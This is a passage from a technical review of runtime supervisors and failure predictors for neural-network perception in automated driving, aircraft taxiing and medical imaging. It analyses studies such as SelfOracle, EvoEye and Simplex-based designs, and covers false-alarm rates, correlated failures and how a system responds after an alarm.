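Together, the checks blocked about half the errors. If each had caught different ones, the combined safety gain would have been 0.127 instead of 0.097, so the checks caught some of the same errors.

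The last column, calculated from the others, shows that the combined checks were little better at blocking errors than random rejection. They rejected 41% of all images and blocked 97 errors per 1,000 images, while rejecting the same number at random would have blocked 82. Supervised accuracy was about 82%, only slightly above the network's 80% without supervision. The check on values inside the network was much more selective than the other two, but on its own it caught only a fifth of the errors.

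Availability cost may overstate the harm from the landing-conditions check, because the check is meant to reject unsuitable approaches even when the network is right. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability they achieved is too low for safety-critical use.

They also tested the system on corrupted images. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the image-properties check blocked every error only because it rejected every image. They consider a high rejection rate acceptable here because such images are rare. In light fog, the check rejected 40% of images. The network was wrong on 22% of the rejected images, slightly below its 24% error rate across all light-fog images, so rejecting images at random would have worked at least as well.

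### When few errors are dangerous

The runway study counts every error equally. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) counts all missed objects in one test and only missed cars directly ahead in another. It uses road images and five supervisors that judge the conditions in each image, such as weather and contrast. One of the five decides at random.

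In the test with all missed objects, the random supervisor had a safety gain of 0.20 and an availability cost of 0.24. A decision tree had a safety gain of 0.19 and Gaussian naive Bayes 0.18, both with an availability cost of 0.21. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every supervisor, but the published totals range from 0.40 to 0.47, so small differences between the supervisors are unreliable. Neither the decision tree nor Gaussian naive Bayes was clearly better than the random supervisor.

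Dangerous errors occurred on fewer than 1% of images. A neural network used as a supervisor blocked most of these errors, with a safety gain of 0.005 and a residual hazard of 0.001, but its availability cost was 0.77. Even if every dangerous error would have led to a crash, as Salvi and colleagues cautiously assume, only 0.6% of the rejected predictions would have caused one. Rejecting them would make the car safer only if the car's response to a rejection failed less than 0.6% of the time.

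Salvi and colleagues' own supervisor, which uses human-readable rules, had an availability cost of only 0.03 but a safety gain of zero. They argue that there was little safety to gain because they had already excluded conditions in which the detector was unreliable. However, developers do not yet have a reason to include a supervisor with no measured safety gain.

### Why a network and its supervisor fail together

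Engineers sometimes estimate the rate of missed errors by multiplying the network's error rate by the share of errors that the supervisor usually misses. This works only if the supervisor is equally good at catching errors on easy and difficult inputs. But the same input may cause both the network and the supervisor to fail. A supervisor that uses softmax values depends on outputs that the network has already got wrong, and one that uses inner layers depends on features that fog or noise may have distorted.

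In the runway study, for example, the check on values inside the network blocked 20% of its errors on ordinary images. With the strongest noise, it blocked only 6%, although the network was wrong four times as often. Dario and colleagues attribute this weakness to the check's close connection with the network, since whatever disturbs one also disturbs the other.

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, worked out the mathematics for any component with a checker. Let *θ*(*x*) be the chance that the component fails on input *x*, and *C*(*x*) the chance that the checker catches the failure. Averaged over all inputs, the rate of undetected failures is

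$$P(\text{undetected}) = \bar{\theta}\,(1-\bar{C}) - \mathrm{cov}(\theta, C)$$

The bars mark averages. The covariance is negative if the checker tends to do worse on inputs where the component fails more often, and subtracting it then raises the rate.

Suppose half of all images are clear and half are foggy:

| | Network is wrong | Supervisor catches errors | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
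| **Clear** | 1% | 90% | 0.1% |
| **Foggy** | 19% | 50% | 9.5% |
| **Average** | 10% | 70% | 4.8% |

The rate of uncaught errors is 4.8%, higher than the 3% obtained by multiplying the model's average error rate (10%) by the supervisor's average miss rate (30%). Nearly all the errors happen in fog, where the supervisor is weakest, so it catches only 52% of them overall. Its average catch rate of 70% is misleading because it weights clear and foggy images equally, although clear images produce few errors to catch.

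The covariance can also be positive, which would make the simple estimate too pessimistic. Popov and Strigini stress that its sign is unknown in advance, so multiplying the averages does not give a safe upper limit. They also warn that a checker's coverage, the share of failures it catches, may change in a new environment. In principle, it could be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on which failures occur there.

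Designers can reduce these shared failures by giving the supervisor different information, such as data from another sensor, but Gottschalk and colleagues' results suggest that some will remain.

### Does a better network make its supervisor more useful?

*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) extended the group's earlier comparison of supervisors. The researchers trained four networks on CIFAR-10, saved each after every tenth pass through the training data, and tested three supervisors on all the saved versions. The supervisors had to distinguish ordinary CIFAR-10 images from other photographs, street-number images and random noise.

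With the other photographs, detection improved almost in proportion to the network's accuracy. The pattern was weaker for street numbers and absent for random noise. With two of the supervisors, the fully trained VGG16 had an AUROC of 0.06 on noise, meaning that these supervisors almost always scored noise as more familiar than real CIFAR-10 images. VGG16 had done better on noise earlier in training, when it was less accurate.

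Among versions of a network whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the supervisors' AUROC varied by up to 0.10 for photographs and 0.20 for street numbers. Even the plain softmax supervisor, which has no settings to adjust, showed this variation. A developer who retrains a network and gets the same accuracy therefore cannot assume that its supervisor works as well as before.

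Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found that a better network can make a supervisor less useful. They trained a network to drive in CARLA and saved five versions. A separate safety monitor used lidar, which the network did not have, and ordinary software to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking. The researchers tested every version in 2,400 scenarios, first without the monitor and then with it. These are the averages for the two safest versions:

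| | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Crashes per km without the monitor** | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| **Crashes prevented by the monitor** | 74% | 58% |
| **Crashes per km with the monitor** | 0.154 | 0.174 |

Version 5 had more training than version 2 and crashed about 30% less often without the monitor. But the crashes it still caused were harder for the monitor to prevent, so it crashed 13% more often than version 2 when both were monitored. Anyone who assumed that the monitor would prevent the same share of crashes as it did for version 2 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the monitored version 5, an underestimate of 39%.

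A supervisor's coverage can fall when the network improves, even if the supervisor itself doesn't change. Suppose a network makes 100 errors and its supervisor can catch 80 of them. If further training removes 60 of those 80 and none of the others, the supervisor catches 20 of the remaining 40. Its coverage has fallen from 80% to 50%, but the same 20 errors get through. If training also introduces a few new errors that the supervisor misses, the system becomes less safe even though the network makes fewer errors overall.

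The cars in this experiment crashed far more often than any real product could, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their set-up also favoured the monitor. It could brake only in the last two seconds before a known crash, so its false alarms could not cause accidents and adding it made every version safer. On a real road, unnecessary hard braking could cause a rear-end collision.

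The two studies are compatible. Henriksson and colleagues used a fixed set of unfamiliar images to test supervisors that rely on the network's own outputs, which can become more informative as the network improves. Terrosi and colleagues tested a separate monitor on the crashes that each version of the network still caused, and those crashes changed with training. A supervisor can become better at recognizing unfamiliar images and still catch a smaller share of the network's remaining errors.

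A better network also raises the standard for the response to a rejection, even if the supervisor catches the same share of errors. Take a supervisor that catches 80% of errors and rejects 5% of correct predictions, again with *h* = 0.1 and *b* = 0:

| Network's error rate | Rejections that are real errors | Highest useful *r* |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 64% | 6.4% |
| **1%** | 14% | 1.4% |
| **0.1%** | 1.6% | 0.16% |

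As the network's errors become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the monitor's rejections. A response to rejections that was safe enough for the old network may then cause more failures than it prevents, unless developers also reduce the false-alarm rate. Terrosi and colleagues therefore recommend retesting the network and monitor together after every change to the network, which takes much more work than testing them separately.

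## Supervisors that predict the failure of the whole system

A supervisor that checks predictions one at a time can miss a failure that builds up from many small errors, such as a car drifting out of its lane. Some supervisors instead monitor a sequence of images or internal signals and predict whether the car will crash or leave the road in the next few seconds. Their developers don't have to decide which individual predictions are wrong.

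The first failure predictors for driving still relied on prediction error. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, 2018) recorded how far a driving model's predictions differed from what human drivers did on real roads, then trained a second model to predict those differences. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) treated any steering error above five degrees as unsafe.

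In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), Stocco, Weiss, Calzana and Tonella reject preset limits on steering error. They argue that even if someone knew the best steering angle for a new situation, it would be hard to say in advance how large a difference counts as an error. They find it more realistic to ask whether a series of inaccurate predictions leads the car to fail, which in their experiments meant colliding or leaving the road.

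### How SelfOracle works

The supervisor SelfOracle uses only the camera images, not the steering prediction, on the assumption that a car is more likely to fail in surroundings unlike those in its training data.

The supervisor first reconstructs the image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a small set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. Stocco and Calzana trained their autoencoder only on normal driving, so it rebuilds a sunny road well and a snowy one badly.

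SelfOracle then measures the reconstruction error, the mean squared difference between the original image *x* and the rebuilt image *x*′:

$$e = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c}\left(x_{ijc} - x'_{ijc}\right)^2$$

*W* and *H* are the width and height of the image in pixels, and *C* is the number of colour channels.

To decide which errors are unusually large, the developers fit a gamma distribution to the errors from normal driving. This is a curve for positive values with a long tail on the right:

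$$f(e) = \frac{\beta^{\alpha}}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\, e^{\alpha-1}\exp(-\beta e)$$

Here *α* sets the shape of the curve and *β* sets its scale. Γ is a standard function that makes the total probability 1. For one autoencoder, the best fit was *α* = 15 and *β* = 392, which gives an average error of 0.038.

The developers set the threshold according to the rate of false alarms they will accept in normal driving, so they need no examples of failures. With those values, 5% of the curve lies above 0.056 and 1% above 0.065.

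Finally, SelfOracle smooths the errors by averaging the most recent ones before comparing them with the threshold, because one odd image has little effect on the car. For example, if it averages over five images, one error of 0.09 and four of 0.04 give 0.05, which is below both thresholds.

### What the 77% means

Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle in the Udacity driving simulator. Three driving networks, one of them DAVE-2, each drove three tracks in eight conditions, for a total of 72 two-lap simulations. One condition matched the training data. The other seven added a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, or the cycle combined with one of these kinds of weather. The strength of these effects rose and fell over 60 seconds.

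The researchers recorded the drives and divided the images into windows of about three seconds. An alarm counted as a correct forecast only if it came more than four seconds before a failure, to leave time for a response. These are the results for the variational autoencoder, one of the two best versions:

| Threshold set for | Failures predicted | False alarms in normal driving | False alarms in changed light and weather |
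|---|---|---|---|
| **5% false alarms** | 77% | 4.6% of windows | 11.9% of windows |
| **1% false alarms** | 56% | 0.2% of windows | 5.2% of windows |

In their introduction, Stocco and Calzana report that SelfOracle predicted 77% of failures up to six seconds ahead, with 1% false alarms in normal driving. But their detailed results show that the 77% came from a looser threshold. At thresholds stricter than 1%, SelfOracle predicted almost nothing, and Stocco and Calzana call it useless at those settings. It still did much better than DeepRoad, an earlier method that compares new images with training images. At the looser threshold, DeepRoad predicted 33% of failures with a similar rate of false alarms.

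The six-second figure also calls for caution. Stocco and Calzana expected forecasts to get much worse further ahead of a failure, but they found only a slight decline. They attribute this to unusual features that were always present on the test tracks, regardless of what the car was about to do. SelfOracle may therefore have detected bad weather more than an approaching crash. At the looser threshold, 1,027 of its 1,432 alarms in changed light and weather came in windows that did not lead to a failure.

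### False alarms per hour

At 20 images a second, a false alarm on 0.1% of images makes 72 false alarms an hour. Consecutive images resemble each other, so the alarms would come in bursts. If each burst contained ten alarms, there would be about seven interruptions an hour.

SelfOracle's rates apply to three-second windows, and an hour contains 1,200 of them. In normal driving, the looser threshold gives about 55 false alarms an hour and the stricter one about 2. In changed light and weather, the looser threshold gives about 143 and the stricter one about 62. A run of consecutive false alarms counts as one in these figures, on the assumption that the first alarm starts a response and the others have no further effect.

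Even two false alarms an hour is a lot if failures are rare. If a car fails once in 100 hours of normal driving, the stricter threshold would produce about 240 false alarms for each failure and miss nearly half of the failures.

### Looking inside the driving network

SelfOracle has no access to the network that steers the car. ThirdEye, a later design, uses attention maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the network's output. It turns each map into a score and raises an alarm if the score is unusually high.

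Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared both designs with ensembles and dropout, using the variance of the steering angles as the uncertainty score. They took the highest score in each short window and set the threshold with a gamma distribution, as SelfOracle does. The test covered 265 failures in the Udacity simulator. Some happened in extreme or moderate weather, and others in sunshine with networks that had deliberately introduced faults. The table shows averages over forecasts one, two and three seconds ahead:

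| Method | Failures predicted | Alarms that were right | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ensemble of 50 networks** | 94% | 96% | 17.7 ms |
| **Ensemble of 5 networks** | 94% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| **Dropout, 32 runs** | 92% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| **SelfOracle** | 79% | 60% | 12.8 ms |
| **ThirdEye** | 88% | 24% | 105 times as long as an ensemble |

ThirdEye predicted more failures than SelfOracle, but three in four of its alarms were false. It was slow because it computes a new map for every image. The ensembles were fast because DAVE-2 is tiny by current standards. Running a large perception network five times would take far longer.

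The averages also don't show that both supervisors predicted fewer failures when they had to predict them earlier. The ensemble of 50 predicted every failure one second ahead and 84% of them three seconds ahead. SelfOracle predicted 94% one second ahead and 64% three seconds ahead. The three-second figures matter most because three seconds was enough to avoid a failure at 30 miles per hour, according to earlier work in the same simulator that Grewal and colleagues cite.

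SelfOracle predicted 57% of the faulty networks' failures, compared with 93% for the ensemble of 50. It misses some failures because it checks only the images. A badly trained network can steer off a sunny road that looks familiar, and the images may become unusual only once the car is out of position.

Grewal and colleagues used recordings from earlier studies and trained new copies of DAVE-2 for their ensembles, so the networks that produced the uncertainty scores were not the ones steering the car when it failed. This makes the ensembles' success harder to interpret. Disagreement among the new copies may show that a situation is difficult for networks of this type, which is useful, but it does not measure the uncertainty of the network in control.

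### Learning from recorded failures

The supervisors in that comparison learn only from normal driving. If developers have recordings of failures, they can train a supervisor to recognize what comes before a failure. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, did this for Baidu Apollo, a driving system with separate modules for perception, trajectory prediction, planning and control. Their monitor combines signals from all four modules: the detected objects, the expected paths of other road users, the car's planned path, and the steering, throttle and braking commands. It uses the last ten time steps to estimate the chance of a collision within three seconds.

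They tested it in the CARLA simulator, on a highway where other vehicles cut in and at an intersection without protected turns. They set every monitor's threshold to give false alarms on 5% or 1% of safe images. Time-to-collision, a traditional measure, estimates when two vehicles would collide if they kept moving as they are.

| Share of unsafe images flagged | Highway, 5% false alarms | Highway, 1% | Intersection, 5% | Intersection, 1% |
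|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time-to-collision** | 23% | 0% | 22% | 2% |
| **SelfOracle** | 31% | 8% | 53% | 24% |
| **EvoEye's monitor, first version** | 47% | 18% | 76% | 54% |
| **EvoEye's monitor, after retraining** | 54% | 22% | 78% | 56% |

To retrain EvoEye, the developers use a search program to find simulated situations in which the monitor misses a collision or raises a false alarm, and they add these to the training data. Retraining helped most with collisions that the first version had missed. In the highway scenario, with false alarms on 1% of safe images, the retrained monitor flagged 14% of the unsafe images in those cases, up from 2%, but it still missed most of them.

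A false-alarm rate of 1% still means hundreds of false alarms an hour. One remedy is to wait for several warnings in a row, which also exposes predictions that succeed by luck. In the highway scenario, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%, SelfOracle gave at least one warning before 97% of collisions, compared with 81% for EvoEye's monitor. But flagging 5% of images at random would also give a warning before about 95% of collisions, because each three-second run-up to a collision contains about 59 images in the test data. When Cheng and colleagues required ten consecutive warnings, SelfOracle detected 12% of the collisions and EvoEye's monitor 35%.

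Waiting for consecutive warnings leaves less time to act, though. When EvoEye's monitor required three in a row, it warned 2.3 seconds before a highway collision on average. A car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) travels about 69 metres in that time and needs about 64 metres to stop when braking at 7 m/s². If the obstacle is stationary, that leaves less than 0.2 seconds to react. Cheng and colleagues took their three-second horizon from research on tightening seat belts before a crash, and they say it does not guarantee enough time to intervene.

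### Six months of real test drives

Kuhn's doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022), used data recorded over six months as BMW prototypes drove themselves on city streets and highways near Munich, with a safety driver at the wheel. The recordings contain 2,549 disengagements, moments when the driver took over or the car's own safety system handed back control.

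Kuhn treats these disengagements as system-level failures because real crashes are too rare to learn from. Disengagements are a looser measure of danger than crashes. Kuhn acknowledges that some would not have led to a crash, and nobody can find out which once a driver has taken over. Some of the labels also come from the car's existing safety system, so the predictor partly learns to predict that system's behavior.

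The training data contain equal numbers of ten-second stretches leading up to a disengagement and ten-second stretches of uninterrupted driving. A classifier that used only the car's speed, steering angle, acceleration and rate of turning was right 79% of the time. One that used camera images was right 85% of the time, and combining both with the planned path raised this to 89%. The combination still predicted over 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead, with false alarms on fewer than 15% of normal stretches.

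Those accuracies depend on the equal mix. If a car disengages once an hour and the predictor classifies each ten-second stretch once, a false-alarm rate of 15% produces about 54 false alarms for every disengagement.

The early warnings may also reflect where the cars were driving. On average, the cars drove much more slowly before a disengagement than in normal stretches, and turned left more. Kuhn notes that left turns at German intersections are more complex than right turns. A classifier could do well seven seconds ahead by recognizing slow city traffic and difficult intersections, without detecting any sign that this particular drive was going wrong. SelfOracle's results in bad weather raise the same doubt. A warning about a difficult place can still help a safety driver pay attention, but it is a poor reason to stop the car every time.

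### When the plan contradicts the reasoning

Newer driving models, called vision-language-action models, offer another signal because they take in camera images and produce a short written explanation as well as a planned path. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked whether the two agree in NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, a 10-billion-parameter model that plans 6.4 seconds ahead. If the explanation describes a lane change but the path stays in the lane, either the explanation or the path is wrong.

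The study collected 150 explanations, each paired with a path, in scenes that a simulator had reconstructed from real drives. People judged a third of the explanations unreliable, usually because they described something that wasn't there, such as a car ahead when the car was in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match their paths. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 paths that matched their explanations (3%).

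A language model can make the comparison automatically, but raw coordinates mislead it. In one example, the text described a small move to the left, while the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original heading. The text and path matched, because the road curved right and the car had moved left within its lane. Adding each point's distance from the lane centre improved the results with all four judging models the team tried.

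With the best judge, Claude Opus 5.5, the check flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths and raised false alarms on 18 of the 91 safe ones. The other two unsafe paths matched the text exactly, so no consistency check could find them. The results also depend on people having removed the unreliable explanations by hand.

Speed is another obstacle, since Alpamayo makes a new plan every tenth of a second. Two judges that wrote out their reasoning took about 4 and 30 seconds per plan. A model that only returns probabilities for fixed answers took about 0.1 seconds, but raised 38 false alarms. Waiting for a second warning in a row had the same trade-off as with EvoEye. With one of the slower judges, it raised the share of alarms that were justified from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

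### Marking the states that lead to failure

Every supervisor that learns from failures needs labeled training data. A recording provides labels only for the paths the car took, while reachability analysis can compute them for a range of starting points.

*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) applies this approach to a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s. A DNN uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it points. A simple controller uses those two estimates to set how fast the aircraft turns. The system fails if the aircraft leaves the runway.

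The aircraft's state *x* consists of its sideways position, its position along the runway and its heading. Let *l* be the distance to the edge of the runway, with negative values outside it. The analysis follows the aircraft from *x* under its own controller and finds the smallest distance it reaches within a time *T*, here eight seconds:

$$V(x) = \min_{0 \le \tau \le T} l\big(\xi_x(\tau)\big)$$

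where *ξ*ₓ(*τ*) is the state of the aircraft after *τ* seconds. If *V*(*x*) is zero or less, the aircraft will leave the runway from that starting point. The set of all such states is the backward reachable tube.

This is hard to calculate because no formula links the aircraft's position to the camera image. Gupta and colleagues placed a grid over the possible states, with 101 values for each of the three quantities. At every grid point, they generated the image in the flight simulator X-Plane and ran the DNN and the controller to find how the aircraft would turn. They then used a numerical solver to compute which states lead off the runway. They repeated this for three runways, two times of day and two kinds of cloud cover. They drew 20,000 random states for each of the 12 combinations and labelled an image unsafe if its state lay inside the tube.

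Tested against these labels, prediction error was an unreliable indicator of danger. In some states the aircraft stayed on the runway despite a large DNN error, and in others it left the runway even though the error was small. Changing the limit on the error did not solve the problem, because an error's effect depends on where the aircraft is when it happens. An aircraft travelling at 5 m/s and pointing 5 degrees away from the centreline moves sideways at 0.44 m/s. It has 23 seconds to correct its course if the edge is 10 metres away, but only 2.3 seconds if the edge is 1 metre away.

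Disagreement within an ensemble of five networks also predicted system failure poorly. In some states the networks agreed on a wrong answer, and near the middle of the range they disagreed although the aircraft was safe. This seems to conflict with the ensembles' strong results in the Udacity simulator, but the difference is probably due to the kinds of failure involved. Strange weather tends to make networks disagree, while a runway marking that resembles the centreline can mislead all of them in the same way.

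Gupta and colleagues trained a classifier on the labelled images to recognize danger from the camera alone. At a new time of day and at two new airports, it found between 90% and 97% of unsafe images. It made most of its mistakes near the boundary of the tube, where almost identical images can have different labels. It also did badly on a runway with yellow lines, which no training runway had.

The labels hold only for one controller in one simulator, and developers have to recompute them if they retrain the DNN. The computation required also limits the method to simple systems. The grid has about a million points for three quantities, and a fourth, such as speed, would raise that to 104 million. A car in traffic would need several more quantities for every vehicle around it.

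### How much depends on the simulator

Several teams have retested SelfOracle in different settings, which gives a rough idea of how well such results hold elsewhere. The teams counted different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Test | Setting | Unsafe cases flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stocco and Calzana** | Udacity, changing weather | 77% of windows before a failure | 11.9% of safe windows |
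| **Grewal and colleagues** | Udacity, weather and faulty networks | 79% of failures | 40% of alarms |
| **Cheng and colleagues** | Apollo in CARLA | 31% and 53% of unsafe images | 5% of safe images |
| **Yu and colleagues** | Scenes rebuilt from real drives | 3 of 9 or 0 of 9 unsafe paths | 16 or 3 of 91 safe paths |

The two results from Yu and colleagues are for two types of autoencoder. SelfOracle did best in the simulator its designers had used, where most failures came with a visible change in the weather. In the later tests, many dangers came from other road users or from the car's own plan, and the image can look ordinary in either case.

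Simulators can also help a supervisor in ways a real road would not. The scenes in Yu and colleagues' test are sharp along the path of the original drive but show visual flaws when the simulated car leaves it. These flaws, which a real camera would not produce, raise the reconstruction error, so SelfOracle can use them to detect that the car has gone off course.

Kuhn's images come from real cameras in real weather, but they don't show what would have happened without a takeover. Simulated drives can show that outcome, including a crash, but only in conditions and traffic that the researchers chose. Cheng and colleagues kept Apollo's own perception software running in CARLA to make its errors more realistic, but they still call for tests on real driving data.

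### Predicting a failure and preventing one

In most of these experiments, including those by Stocco and Calzana, Grewal and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues, the alarms were scored but had no effect on the car. Kuhn's safety drivers did take over, but the predictor had not prompted them. Such tests count an alarm four seconds before a crash as a success even if no response could have avoided the crash, and they count a false alarm as one error even if sudden braking would have caused an accident. An alarm that changes how the car drives also changes the images that follow, and a recording cannot show those images.

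Terrosi et al. and Guerin et al. tested monitors in CARLA that braked the car. These monitors responded to current obstacles or unreliable detections and did not learn to forecast failures. Among the forecasting studies here, only Gupta et al. connected the alarm to the controls. Each time their classifier flagged an image, the aircraft slowed by 0.01 m/s. The controller sets the turning rate separately from the speed, so a slower aircraft drifts less while it turns back.

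In one test case, the share of starting states that led off the runway fell from 28.2% to 16.9%, a reduction of 40%. On the same runway, the classifier had detected about 92% of unsafe images. Much of the gap between 40% and 92% may arise because each alarm slows the aircraft only slightly. Stopping from 5 m/s takes 500 alarms, which is 25 seconds at 20 images a second, and from some states the aircraft would reach the edge long before then.

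The 40% may be too generous. The analysis covers only the next eight seconds, so an aircraft that slows down and therefore leaves the runway after nine seconds counts as safe. The measure also leaves out the time lost when the aircraft slows for a false alarm.

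## What the system does after an alarm

Gupta and colleagues made their simulated aircraft slow down slightly at each alarm, but a system can respond in many other ways. The choice matters because rejecting a prediction makes the system safer only if the response is less dangerous than acting on the prediction would have been.

### Possible responses

| Response | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
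| **Reuse the last good value** | A short gap and a situation that changes slowly | Long gaps, bends, new obstacles |
| **Switch to a simpler controller** | Data that does not come from the faulty component, and a situation the controller can handle | Both controllers use the same bad data, or the switch comes too late |
| **Slow down or stop** | Enough time, and a place where standing still is safe | Junctions, busy motorways, aircraft in flight |
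| **Hand over to a person** | Someone who is available and has time to understand the situation | Emergencies, distracted people, many requests at once |
| **Ask for a better input** | A user or sensor that can supply one, and time to wait | Most moving vehicles |

Reusing the last value works for very short gaps. A car that processes 20 images per second and rejects one of them can hold its steering angle for another 50 milliseconds. At 20 m/s, it travels 1 metre in that time. If it rejected ten images in a row, it would travel 10 metres with an outdated steering angle, which could be too far in a bend.

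For a longer gap, a vehicle can use dead reckoning, which estimates its position from its last known position, its speed and its heading. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) lists this as one fallback for an aircraft that uses a DNN to follow the centreline while taxiing. The estimate gets worse with time. If the assumed heading is wrong by 2 degrees, an aircraft moving at 5 m/s is 1 metre away from its estimated position after about 6 seconds. Another response therefore has to follow dead reckoning, and the paper also lists stopping the aircraft and contacting a remote operator.

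Asking for a better input suits products where waiting does no harm. Weiss and Tonella give the example of a customer-facing system that asks the user for more information when an input is unclear. The added information can reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

### Handing over to a person

Weiss and Tonella also describe a medical imaging system that gives no assessment when uncertainty is high and leaves the case to a doctor. They do not measure how this affects doctors' workload or accuracy, but the effect depends on how many scans the supervisor sends to a doctor and how many of the network's errors are among them. Suppose a network reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. If its supervisor sends 200 scans to a doctor, including 40 of the 50 errors, the doctor reads a fifth of the scans instead of all of them.

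| Doctor's error rate on the 200 scans | Doctor's errors | Network's accepted errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **10%** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **20%** | 40 | 10 | 50 |

If the doctor misreads 20% of these scans, the handover brings no improvement. Doctors may misread these scans more often than usual, because the supervisor selects scans that are difficult for the network, and some of them will be difficult for people too.

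Drivers may not have the time to think that doctors usually have. Haq and colleagues allowed 2.7 seconds for a driver to react and brake. A car at 20 m/s travels up to 54 metres in that time. A driver who has stopped paying attention needs longer, and the operator of the Uber car in Tempe began braking only after the collision.

Remote staff face a further delay because they must first connect to the vehicle. After a collision in San Francisco in 2023, staff at the robotaxi company Cruise connected to the car within 5 seconds. A car at 20 m/s travels 100 metres in 5 seconds. Remote staff can help a stopped car that cannot continue on its own, but the delay usually makes them too late to prevent a crash.

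### Is there enough time?

A response can prevent a failure only if the system detects the problem, decides what to do and completes the manoeuvre before the failure would occur:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{manoeuvre}} < T$$

Here *T* is the time from the first detectable sign of trouble to the failure. A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking gently at 3 m/s² takes 6.7 seconds and 67 metres to stop. SelfOracle predicted some failures up to six seconds ahead, but a car that started braking then would still be moving at 2 m/s six seconds later. It would stop too late if it had to be stationary by a fixed time, for example because a failing power supply was about to cut off its steering.

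When the danger is a stationary obstacle, distance matters more than time. An obstacle six seconds away is 120 metres ahead, so the car can stop with 53 metres to spare. It would cover those 53 metres in 2.7 seconds at its original speed, and this is the time available for detection and decision. The table gives the same margin for other warning times, all at 20 m/s:

| Warning time | Distance to obstacle | Time to detect and decide, braking at 3 m/s² | Braking at 7 m/s² |
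|---|---|---|---|
| **6 s** | 120 m | 2.7 s | 4.6 s |
| **4 s** | 80 m | 0.7 s | 2.6 s |
| **3 s** | 60 m | None | 1.6 s |
| **2 s** | 40 m | None | 0.6 s |

A supervisor that waits for ten consecutive warnings at 20 images per second uses up about half a second of this margin. Hard braking leaves more time but makes a rear-end collision more likely. The risk of the response therefore depends partly on how early the alarm comes.

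### When to return to normal

Suppose a supervisor rejects predictions with an uncertainty score of 0.35 or more, and the predictions for four consecutive images score 0.34, 0.36, 0.33 and 0.37. A system that responds to each score separately would switch modes three times in a fifth of a second. If the fallback is braking, the car would jerk between braking and accelerating.

Designers can prevent this with *hysteresis*, which makes it harder for the system to return to normal operation than to leave it. For example, the system could leave normal operation when the score reaches 0.35 and return only after the score has stayed below 0.25 for three seconds.

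He and colleagues use timing rules for a similar purpose. One rule allows a heading estimate outside ±10 degrees if it lasts less than 2 seconds. Another allows at most three such glitches in 20 seconds. A third requires a heading error above 10 degrees to fall to 8 degrees or less within about 10 seconds, so an error that hovers around 10 degrees does not count as corrected.

These rules leave less warning time. Ignoring a problem for 2 seconds may be acceptable for a taxiing aircraft, which travels at most 10 metres in that time at the 5 m/s speed limit that He and colleagues set. A car at 20 m/s would travel 40 metres.

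The response to an alarm can lower the score, so a low score does not always mean that the problem is over. For example, a car that slows down gets sharper images, but if it speeds up again because the score has fallen, the blur and the alarm return. A policy can avoid this cycle by also requiring evidence that the cause is gone, or a person's approval, before the system resumes normal operation.

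Gupta and colleagues' aircraft returns to its usual controller as soon as one image looks normal. Switching back and forth does little harm because each alarm barely changes the aircraft's speed. If an alarm triggered a stronger response, such as a full stop, the same rule could be dangerous.

### When responses conflict

A system with several supervisors can receive several instructions at once. Suppose the supervisor of a car's lane-keeping DNN rejects its output and requests a stop, while another monitor detects a lorry approaching fast from behind and requests a move onto the hard shoulder. Stopping could cause a rear-end collision, but moving over requires the lane position that the first supervisor has just rejected.

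Each response makes sense on its own, so testing the supervisors separately would not reveal the problem. Weiss and Tonella's warning that complex systems need a properly designed healing policy applies here. The policy has to specify which response takes priority and which responses remain possible when a component is unreliable. Five components that can each be in normal or fallback mode already have 32 combinations of modes, before the policy takes traffic into account.

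### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for switching to a simpler controller is the Simplex architecture, which Nesti and colleagues used on their rover. Bansal and colleagues credit it to Lui Sha, a member of their team. Engineers can prove that the simple controller keeps the system safe if it takes over under certain conditions, so the monitor has to switch to it before the capable controller takes the system outside them.

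A car approaching a barrier at 20 m/s needs 67 metres to stop if its simple controller only brakes, at 3 m/s². If the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, the car moves 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch to the simple controller while the barrier is still at least 69 metres away. Until then, the capable controller can issue any command that does not make the car go faster. The proof that the car will stop in time depends on the brakes, the distance measurement and the switch, but not on how often the DNN is wrong.

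The proof fails if a DNN supplies the distance measurement and misses the barrier, because the monitor then has no reason to switch. *Perception Simplex*, an earlier design on which Bansal and colleagues build, adds a second obstacle detector that uses lidar and conventional geometry instead of machine learning. It is certain to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

$$y \ge kx + b$$

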